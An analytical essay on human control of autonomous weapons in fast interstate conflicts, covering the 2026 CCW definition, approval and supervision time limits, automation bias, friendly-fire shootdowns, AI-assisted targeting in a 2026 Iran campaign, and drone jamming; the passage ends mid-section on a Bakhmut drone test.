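# Human Control of Autonomous Weapons in Fast Conflicts and Escalation Between States

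## What human control of a weapon means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. People still design it, buy it, decide to use it and switch it on, but nobody has to choose the specific target it hits. The category includes both guns that have defended warships against missiles for decades and small drones with a camera and image-recognition software. Many of these weapons are human-controllable, meaning they are built so that people can approve, limit, supervise or stop their attacks. If that control fails in a fast conflict between states, the weapon may kill the wrong people, and the states may end up in a larger war than either government chose.

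### Which weapons count as autonomous

For years the usual definition came from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which called a weapon autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) with no further intervention by an operator. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes this definition as the most common one. States had no agreed definition until 4 September 2026, when one was adopted by consensus in a group of governmental experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The new definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of killing people by doing so, with no intervention by the person operating it.

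Just before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record what the experts meant by "capable". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. On this reading, a gun that can fire by itself is an autonomous weapon even when a sailor approves every shot.

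Sari sees a difficulty in the other half of the formula, on components. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which excluded, for example, a military weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. The agreed text covers components "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that people cannot always tell in advance which combination makes up the weapon. This is a problem for lawyers, and probably a bigger one for a commander who has to decide who monitors which part.

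*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its environment. The user supplies a description of a target, such as a radar transmitting on certain frequencies, and the weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that fits. The user therefore does not know, when activating the weapon, exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

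### Four powers over an attack

"Control" covers several different things that a person may be able to do about such an attack, and they have different requirements.

In one form of human control, the weapon identifies a possible target but does not fire until a person approves the attack. The person needs some information about the target, enough time to judge it and, if the weapon is far away, a working communications link.

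A person can also limit attacks in advance. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the expert group worked from, lists the usual limits on the types of target, the duration and geographical scope of the operation, and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself. Under the draft, the system must also be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise it could loosen the other limits itself. Boulanin and colleagues treat control of the surroundings as a separate measure, such as keeping civilians out of the area while the weapon is active. A state can do this much more easily around its own bases than over an enemy's territory.

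Limits need no communications link or fast human reactions after launch. However, a person sets them in advance, so they can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike. The bus was a lawful target when someone wrote the target description, and it still fits that description after the soldiers have left. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

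Supervising an attack means watching what the weapon does as it happens, and stopping an attack means being able to call it off. Boulanin and colleagues group the two as forms of human-machine interaction, but it is better to separate them because either can fail alone. A supervisor may see a missile turn towards the wrong ship too late to stop it, while an operator with a working abort command may lack the information that would show they need to use it.

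The 2025 draft blurs the difference between limiting a weapon in advance, which is useful, and being able to stop an attack. It calls for states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it contains a mechanism for destroying or disabling itself. A munition that destroys itself after two hours would meet that requirement even if nobody could stop it during those two hours.

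### In, on and out of the loop

The more familiar vocabulary describes a person's position relative to a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) credits the three-part version to the campaigning organization Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Whoever launched the weapon may still have limited it tightly, but those limits are then the only control over it.

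These labels describe how a weapon is being used at a given moment, and the same weapon can move from one to another. The Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that serves US Navy ships as a last defence against cruise missiles. Waiting for a crew member to approve each shot could mean losing the ship, so, as Leys explains, the crew can set the gun to acquire and engage incoming missiles automatically. Switching to that setting moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. They give up approval but keep the other three powers, and much of their control then comes from the limits on the gun, which has a short range and fires at objects flying towards the ship.

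Leys also reports a more basic complaint from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. The board thought the labels direct too much attention to the computer and too little to how it and its operator share the work. An aircraft might navigate and find targets by itself but leave the decision to fire to a pilot, and this division might shift several times in one flight. The complaint is fair and is a reason to ask about each power separately, though the labels remain useful as shorthand.

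The loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it, is at the opposite end of the range from the Phalanx. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) gives the example of the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, which homes in on radar signals. Its users choose the area and the kind of radar, but not which radar it hits. When it strikes depends largely on the enemy, because it cannot find a radar that stays switched off. Leys places loitering munitions among the weapons most distant from their handlers in space and time. If such a weapon has no link back to its operator, people can control it after launch only through limits they set beforehand.

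Drones that lock on to a target are harder to classify. The operator marks a vehicle through the drone's camera, and software then steers the drone into it, even if the operator's signal fades on the way. A person has therefore approved the attack on that particular vehicle. In his statement of 4 September, the chair distinguished targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. Only a weapon that chooses within a class clearly meets the definition, so a drone that can only follow the one truck its operator marked probably falls outside it. If the same drone can lose the truck and pick out another one like it, it can select targets, and on the chair's reading it is an autonomous weapon whether or not anybody uses the feature.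 A software update could therefore change how the drone is classified without changing anything an observer could see.

### Meaningful human control

None of the four powers is worth much if a person cannot use it in practice. An operator who has two seconds to accept a target, and sees only a symbol on a map, formally approves the attack but does not have meaningful human control over it. That standard requires a person to have enough information, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Article 36, an organization that campaigns on weapons law, has promoted the phrase "meaningful human control". Its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) backed wording that would treat a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input" after activation, so that states could not escape the rules by adding a token human step.

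The standard also applies to the weapon itself. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected when the experts' draft dropped a line requiring the weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. It argued that control is not meaningful without those qualities, which seems right, since a person cannot responsibly limit or approve effects they cannot foresee. By August 2026 the draft again contained similar requirements, and the ICRC urged states to keep them.

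Critics object, with plenty of evidence, that the phrase hides a disagreement about how much control is enough. Boulanin and colleagues list the rival formulas states have used, in which control, judgement, involvement, supervision or authority may be "appropriate", "sufficient" or "adequate". They think that these all express the same concern at some level, but that the proposals differ on how and when people should exercise control, which is most of what a commander or an engineer needs to know. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether a person could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. The answer determines whether any choice of limits could put a Harpy under human control.

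In September 2026, the experts agreed by consensus that the use of these weapons requires human judgement and control, but they did not settle what human control means. Türkiye, Russia and Austria all joined the consensus. Türkiye recorded its view that human control does not mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia called human control important and said that states should decide its specific forms for themselves, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that humans must always remain in control.

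The objection is largely correct about the diplomacy, but the phrase is still useful. Boulanin and colleagues defend talk of human control, arguing that it moved the debate away from definitions of technology, which soon become outdated, and towards what people have to do. The phrase also works fairly well as a test of a particular attack, because one can ask who could have stopped it, what they could see and how long they had.

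### Escalation and crisis stability

The law of war is mainly about whom a weapon hits. Between states, a further worry is escalation, a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant. Two governments can disagree about whether an act crossed that threshold.

Suppose two navies face each other in a disputed strait. If one government orders its ships to sink a patrol boat to show that it is willing to fight, the escalation is deliberate. If it orders what it considers a minor local strike on a coastal radar, but the other side relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack, the escalation is inadvertent. The government intended the strike but did not expect the other side to see it as crossing a threshold. If a ship's gun malfunctions and shoots down a patrol aircraft, the escalation is accidental, because nobody in authority intended the act.

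Autonomous weapons can contribute to all of these kinds of escalation, and it is not always obvious which kind has occurred. Leys describes two ways in which a state's own weapon might unexpectedly fire the first shot: it could malfunction, or it could adopt a strategy of striking first that its commanders did not foresee. Both count as accidental escalation, although in the second case the software may have worked as its engineers built it to. A radar-hunting munition launched deliberately with broad limits could instead cause inadvertent escalation by destroying the wrong radar. The ability to stop an attack may prevent an accident if someone notices the problem in time, but it does little against inadvertent escalation, because the commander sees nothing wrong until the other side responds.

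Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. Even without trust or goodwill, each side must believe that it can wait another hour without making a serious military mistake. The physicist Jürgen Altmann, quoted in *Stepping back from the brink*, argued in 2004 that autonomous weapons on both sides would create "strong pressures for fast attack" because action and reaction would follow each other so quickly. If he is right, a state that insists on human approval for each attack keeps time for its leaders to think, but it may also fear that a rival without this requirement will strike first.

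Conflict threatens the four powers in different ways. People need time to approve or stop an attack, and fast engagements don't leave them that time. If they are far from the weapon, they also need a communications link, which an enemy can jam. Supervision depends on information that may arrive late or not at all. Limits on the weapon still hold when the link is broken, but a government that is afraid of losing can loosen them, and so can a proxy force that receives the weapon from its sponsor. A statement that a weapon is under human control therefore omits important information unless it specifies which of the four powers people would keep under each of these pressures.

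## Supervising a weapon when there are only seconds to decide

Whether a person can approve an attack in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a warship defending itself against an anti-ship missile. The crew cannot act before a sensor detects the missile, and there is a distance inside which shooting it down no longer helps, because the wreckage would hit the ship anyway. The missile's flight between those two points is the window for a decision, less whatever time the ship's own equipment uses to form a track, launch an interceptor and fly it out:

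time available = (detection distance − last useful intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − system delay

A person needs time to notice a missile, understand what it is, decide what to do and act on the decision. If these steps together take longer than the time available, nobody can approve the shot, whatever the regulations require.

### A missile over the horizon

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 4 or 5 metres when it is about 27 km away. If the ship must intercept the missile at least 1.5 km away, the missile has 25.5 km to cover before that point. This takes 85 seconds at 300 metres per second (a little below the speed of sound) and about 28 seconds at 900. If the ship's equipment uses ten seconds of that, the crew has 75 seconds to decide at the slower speed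 and about 18 at the faster one. These numbers are illustrative, since a real ship's would depend on the weather, the radar and the interceptor.

Ten seconds is a reasonable allowance for judging a single missile, so even the faster missile leaves time for human approval. If eight missiles arrive together, one person needs 80 seconds to judge them all.

| Missile speed | Time before system delay | Time after a 10-second delay | Missiles one person can judge | People needed for eight missiles |
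|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 85 s | 75 s | 7 | 2 |
| 900 m/s | 28 s | 18 s | 1 | 8 |

Tripling the missile's speed quadruples the number of people needed, because the system delay stays the same when the window shrinks, and the eight seconds left after the first judgment are too short for another.

The navy can gain time for human control by using better sensors. If an aircraft carrying a radar sees the 900-metre-per-second missile at 100 km, the crew has about 99 seconds after the delay, and one person can again judge all eight. If that aircraft's radar fails, the crew can no longer approve each shot, even though nobody has changed the rules or the weapon.

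### More attacks than one person can judge

In a longer raid, attacks arrive irregularly, so an operator falls behind even when attacks come more slowly, on average, than the operator can judge them. Suppose each judgment takes ten seconds and attacks come at random, twelve seconds apart on average. By a standard result in queueing theory, each new attack then waits an average of 25 seconds before the operator looks at it, because random arrivals bunch together. That wait is longer than the whole window for the faster missile. If attacks come more often than every ten seconds on average, the backlog grows until the raid ends.

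A commander in this position can add operators, let one person approve attacks in groups, or delegate the decision to the machine. More operators help, but they have to coordinate so that they don't all choose the same target, and an attacker can probably add cheap drones faster than a navy can train people.

Group approval means that a person makes one decision for a whole group of objects, such as everything approaching from the north-east at low altitude and high speed. This is quick, and it may be sound if the group contains only missiles. However, the person judges a description rather than each object, so the same decision applies to a friendly jet that fits the description. Group approval amounts to setting limits in advance, but only shortly before the weapon acts.

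When a Phalanx crew sets its gun to fire automatically, it delegates the decision to fire, which changes what happens if a person reacts too slowly. If the gun needs approval and the person doesn't give it in time, the gun doesn't fire and the missile may hit the ship. In automatic mode, the gun fires unless someone stops it in time, which endangers any aircraft it has misidentified. A crew that expects missiles will usually prefer the risk to aircraft, with good reason, but pilots flying nearby may not.

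### Shortages that people create

A sea-skimming missile leaves little time to decide because of its speed, which the defender can't control. In other cases, people create the time shortage themselves. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the first kind of shortage inherent and the second induced. The paper is about decision-support software, which recommends targets or courses of action but leaves the decision to a person, so it is not strictly an autonomous weapon. But a person who approves its recommendations does much the same job as one who approves an autonomous weapon's attacks.

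Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as their example of an inherent scarcity of time, since leaders typically have less than 30 minutes between a missile's launch and its impact. They doubt that faster detection by AI would give leaders more time to decide, as some people hope. Even a very accurate system might occasionally report an attack that is not happening, and since the result could be nuclear war, somebody would have to check each warning. Checking may use up the minutes saved, particularly if nobody can see how the system reached its answer. However, their argument does not rest on measured times, and leaders would have to check warnings from older sensors too. Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on how much extra checking it requires, which nobody can determine without testing a particular system.

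Their example of induced scarcity is the Israeli military's use of targeting software in Gaza, as anonymous sources described it to the magazines +972 and Local Call. One source said automation had raised production from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person the software marked, mainly to check that the target was male, although the software was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases. Sources said their superiors pressed them to approve more targets, and they believed they were judged by output. The Israeli military has said that its analysts examine targets independently.

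The reported figures concern different software, so combining them gives only a rough sense of scale. At 20 seconds each, a hundred targets would take one officer 33 minutes. Ten officers each working an eight-hour day could spend 48 minutes on each target. If the sources are right, the 20-second review resulted from the army's decisions about staffing and priorities, and the army could have allowed more time by assigning more reviewers or accepting fewer targets.

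An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes the resulting dilemma. If reviewers redo the software's work, the military loses much of the speed it bought the software for, but if they don't, they may add little beyond a signature. The article argues that if real review is impossible at the chosen pace, a military should slow the process, narrow its scope, or admit that the machine is deciding and arrange accountability to match. That seems right to me when the military itself created the shortage of time. It is less helpful to a crew with 18 seconds, because they can't slow the missile.

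Imposed and created shortages of time are not always easy to tell apart. A captain who sails close to a hostile coast has chosen to have less warning of an attack, and fear of a faster rival can make a created shortage feel imposed.

### Strike rates in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how hard it is to infer the quality of human review from the pace of strikes. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Forces News reported in *One thousand five hundred strikes 24 hours* that Israel hit 500 in the opening phase. By 11 March the American total had passed 5,500, and after 38 days the White House put it above 13,000.

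The American figure for the first day works out to an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average was about one every three minutes over the first twelve days and about one every four minutes over all 38 days.

These intervals don't measure how long anyone spent on each target. According to The Washington Times (2026), Caine said that the opening strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets. Reviewers can also work in parallel. To strike 42 targets an hour with an hour's review for each, a military needs 42 teams working around the clock. With 20 seconds for each, it needs less than a quarter of one person's time. The daily total is the same either way, so the published rates are compatible with careful review and with almost none.

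The rates would be more informative for targets that the military found during the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the main American software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, ranks targets and suggests which unit should strike them. After an attack, it can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). To judge whether this human control was meaningful, we would need to know how many people reviewed targets, how many minutes they spent on newly found ones and what share they rejected.

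Maven is targeting software, not a weapon. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates a person has approved does not choose its own target, so most of these strikes are evidence about how quickly people approve targets, not about how autonomous weapons behave.

One strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and outdated data. In September, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an internal Pentagon inquiry had found old intelligence, delays in updating satellite images and too much trust in AI. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab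 Strike* (2026), and the role of AI remained unresolved.

These accounts differ on how much blame belongs to the software, but they agree that the information was old. Semafor noted that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that reviewers who did not compare recent images with older ones had little reason to doubt the target. Ten more minutes might have saved the school if reviewers had spent them comparing photographs, but probably not if they had only reread the same file. Extra time improves a decision only if the person can independently check the information from the machine or the file.

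### Four aircraft shot down by mistake

Air defence has a longer record, and official investigators have examined several of its worst errors.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The captain ordered the attack, so a person was in the loop, but he had learned that the aircraft might be a threat just under four minutes earlier.

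His crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The airliner was actually climbing, and Aegis had recorded this correctly. An operator had also reported a military identification code, but he had left his equipment directed at the airport, so the code probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read its data. The main fault was human, but the displays made the mistake harder to catch because a sailor had to compare successive altitude figures to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

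On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq War, a US Army Patriot battery, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The error began in the Patriot's software, which classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The jet had also not answered the battery's identification signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. British investigators blamed, among other things, very broad classification criteria, faulty identification procedures and equipment, and training that had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

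On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile, a threat that leaves a crew very little time. According to published accounts, the battery's launchers were set to fire automatically, so they needed no further approval once the crew had made them ready. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) summarises the two cases as a cascade of human and machine failures, started by an error in an automated aid and made worse by an organisational habit of relying on automatic settings.

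The Defense Science Board later observed that such trust in the software suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew trained to expect few false alarms would therefore be badly wrong, even though the system was right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time.

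People and machines both failed in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later the Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Here too a person was in the loop, since the captain had decided to engage. He believed the jets were anti-ship missiles like those the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing at the ships.

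Much of the equipment that should have shown him his mistake was not working properly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of the ship's identification system and of Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. These problems left less time to decide or removed ways to check a target. After a change of shift, the new operators did not know that the identification system had failed, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

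Even so, the investigators concluded that people across the group of ships had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the decision firmly, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They judged the captain's decision imprudent and wrong given all the information available to him, but recognised that earlier decisions and faults, some beyond his control, had constrained him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the shootdown partly to a lack of joint training. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

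There was also a separate failure to stop the attack. According to Marine Corps Times, somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", yet the officer responsible for watching the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An order in the first few seconds might have spared the second crew a narrow escape. Going by the timing in the missile example, five minutes would have been ample, but the officer first had to realize that the ship was firing by mistake.

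These cases count against two simple remedies, adding a person and removing one. Adding a person would not have saved Flight 655, because a person made the error while the computer held the correct data. The Tornado would still have been shot down with no person involved, because the computer had misclassified it. The cases also cast some doubt on the common view that autonomy is safe in less cluttered settings. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader's account of a mistaken attack he authorised in Afghanistan, argues that machines cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat but may work in settings such as the open ocean or structured airspace. Ramos is probably right that a street is harder than the sky, but all four aircraft were in the sky, where friendly and civilian traffic can create enough clutter to cause mistakes.

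### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Patriot cases fit this description well, but the Vincennes case does not, because the ship's crew believed something that their own system's data contradicted.

Horowitz and Kahn tested the tendency on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten test rounds, with ten seconds per aircraft in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. The pictures hid some or all of the aircraft's identifying features.

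After most answers, participants saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The main measure was how often participants changed their answers.

They switched 23% of the time overall. With an AI suggestion, people with the least knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those in the middle and fell to 16% among those with the most. This supports the researchers' prediction that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after an AI suggestion,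 compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores.

People also deferred to human analysts. They switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the researchers described the source as extensively tested and trained, but the AI was more persuasive when they described the source as still in testing. A navy that replaced its software with a confident junior analyst might therefore still have a problem with deference.

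A decision aid is meant to help people change wrong answers to right ones, so switching alone doesn't show bias. A separate measure, which compares helpful switches with harmful ones, is more informative. Among participants who had done badly in practice, only about half of the switches were helpful for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

The experiment is weaker evidence about combat. The participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake. The harder rounds gave them less time but also worse pictures, and always came last, so the rise of roughly 3.5 points in switching in those rounds can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary people are a fair proxy because relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification. That may be true, but the participants answered before they saw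 the suggestion. An operator at a console often sees the machine's label first, which could make independent judgment harder.

Amoroso and colleagues offer reasons why an operator with only seconds to decide would tend to accept the software's recommendation. People under time pressure tend to rely on fast, automatic thinking, to treat the information in front of them as all there is, and to stay close to the first answer they see. Incentives may also favour acceptance, since an operator who wrongly overrides the software can expect personal blame, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. The incentive is stronger in a ship's combat centre, where wrongly rejecting a missile warning may kill everyone in the room.

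### Whether training and better displays can restore judgment

If operators defer because they misunderstand the machine, better preparation should help. Amoroso and colleagues recommend training operators to be sceptical of the software as well as to operate it. They also want displays that people can interpret under stress, deliberately slower high-stakes decisions, and a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command. The experiment offers some support for training, since people who were better at the task or knew more about AI deferred less. However, it compared people whose backgrounds already differed and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that training would have the same effect.

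After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy found that the identification fault affected other ships. Officers told TWZ that the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and began 15 training initiatives. These repairs are sensible, but the spending doesn't show that crews now judge better. A stronger test would be to falsely label a friendly aircraft as a missile during an exercise, without warning the crew, and record how many challenge the label and how long they take.

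Preparation can also reduce the number of people needed. Suppose that training and clearer displays cut the time for one judgment from ten seconds to six. In the 18-second window, one person could then judge three missiles, and three people could handle the salvo of eight that previously required eight people. If the attacker responds by sending 24 missiles, though, the ship needs eight people again. Faster missiles or a shorter radar range would also shrink the window, which training cannot lengthen.

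## What happens when the communications link is jammed

A warship's crew is on board with its gun, so an enemy cannot easily cut off their control of it. The operator of a small attack drone may be 10 km away and usually depends on a radio link to receive video and send commands. If that link fails completely, the operator can no longer approve, supervise or stop an attack, however much time there is, and only the limits set before launch still constrain the drone.

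### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a receiver uses, and the receiver loses the real signal once the noise is strong enough by comparison. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so the balance at the drone is roughly:

noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power and the drone is halfway between them, the jammer's noise is as strong as the operator's signal. If the drone is 10 km from the operator and 500 metres from a jammer beside the target, the noise is 400 times as strong as the signal. Hills, better antennas and radios that hop between frequencies all change these figures, but the link generally gets worse as the drone nears the target, when the operator most needs it.

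Video travels from the drone to the operator, so its receiver is beside the operator, about 10 km from the jammer. The jammer is no closer to that receiver than the drone is, so it needs more power to block video than to block commands. However, a small drone's transmitter is weak, and a hill or a line of trees can block the video signal as the drone descends. Video and commands can therefore fail at different times.

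### Losing video, commands and position

Suppose an armed drone is looking for trucks on a road, and its operator has to approve any attack. If the video fails before the command link, the operator can no longer judge a target or watch what the drone does, and so cannot meaningfully approve an attack or supervise the drone. The operator can still order the drone to turn back, but cannot see whether that is necessary. The drone can climb until the picture returns, wait, or carry on with its last command.

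If jamming blocks the operator's commands but not the drone's video, the operator can watch but cannot approve or stop an attack. A drone that needs approval for each attack then cannot start a new one, unless its designers made it treat a lack of response as approval. But if the operator approved an attack on a truck ten seconds before the jamming, the drone may be able to finish that attack by itself. The operator might see a bus pull up beside the truck and be unable to call the drone off.

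Losing satellite navigation matters less while the video works, because the operator can steer by landmarks. If the video link is lost too, the loss of navigation weakens even the limits set before launch, since restricting attacks to a certain area depends on the drone locating itself. If it navigates by compass and airspeed alone, an undetected side wind of 5 metres per second will carry it 3 km off course in ten minutes. False navigation signals can be worse, because the drone may register a position inside its permitted area while it is over a village outside. A time limit is more reliable because it needs only a clock.

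Drones can find their position without GPS, for example by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. According to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Jamming can also become less effective over time. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian countermeasures. Researchers attributed the improvement to a satellite-related upgrade.

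When a drone loses its link, it can do one of several things, depending on what its designers and users chose in advance.

| Response | What the drone needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Its position and enough battery | It brings live explosives back and may reveal the launch site |
| Wait for the link | Battery and a safe place to circle | It runs out of power or the enemy shoots it down |
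| Land | Clear ground | The enemy captures it, or a civilian finds it |
| Destroy itself | A working fuse | It explodes or falls on people below |
| Continue | A stored target or target description | The scene changes and nobody can stop the attack |

A jammed drone can carry out its attack while the jamming lasts only if it continues its mission without the link. If it does anything else, the jammer has protected the target, at least for the moment. A military that expects heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to build drones that continue, and human control over those drones depends on what a person decided before the link failed.

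### Steering the last stretch

The usual solution in Ukraine leaves the choice of target to the operator. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026) described drones that people still flew by hand, with neural networks to recognise objects and steer the last stretch. This is called terminal guidance, and the lock-on drones described earlier use it. Once the operator has marked a vehicle, jamming near it no longer protects it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), until recently the two sides had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target.

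With terminal guidance, a person can still approve the attack but may briefly be unable to supervise or stop it. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 100 km per hour hits 18 seconds later. Somebody could walk up to the target vehicle in that time, but the operator saw the scene only seconds earlier, and an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. Locking on from farther away defeats more jammers but makes the operator's approval a weaker safeguard. At 2 km, the gap grows to 72 seconds, and the vehicle is smaller in the picture, so the operator knows less about it when approving the attack.

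The effect of terminal guidance on hit rates is hard to estimate because there seems to be no sound published comparison of the same drones with and without it under the same jamming. Even an accurate figure can mislead if it leaves out drones that never reached the target area. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on, and 30 hit. The hit rate is 75% for drones that locked on but 30% for drones launched. Units may also save their better drones for easier or more valuable targets, so a fair test would have to assign drones to targets at random.

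### Keeping the link with a cable

A drone can stay connected to its operator despite jamming through a fibre-optic cable that it unwinds as it flies. The cable carries video and commands as light, which a radio jammer cannot interfere with. The operator can approve the target, watch the approach and turn the drone away until the last moment, even when the drone is behind a hill. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study of American plans for autonomous weapons, notes that Ukrainian forces went back to wire-guided drones because of jamming.

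The spool adds weight and sets the maximum range, and the fibre can snag or break. If it breaks, the drone is in the same position as one whose radio has failed. Within the cable's range, though, this is the best of these methods for human control, because the operator keeps all four powers. It is also evidence against the claim that jamming forces a military to let the weapon decide.

Radio links can also be intermittent. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an interview with a Ukrainian drone trainer, reports the growing use of uncrewed "motherships" for small drones and describes a cat-and-mouse game in which operators exploit momentary vulnerabilities. If jamming comes and goes or covers only some frequencies, a drone that waits a minute may still get approval.

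### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Some weapons need no link because they choose their own targets inside an area that people have set. The best-known Ukrainian example is a test around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the east of the country. New Scientist published the original report on 10 June 2026, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) has the same title.

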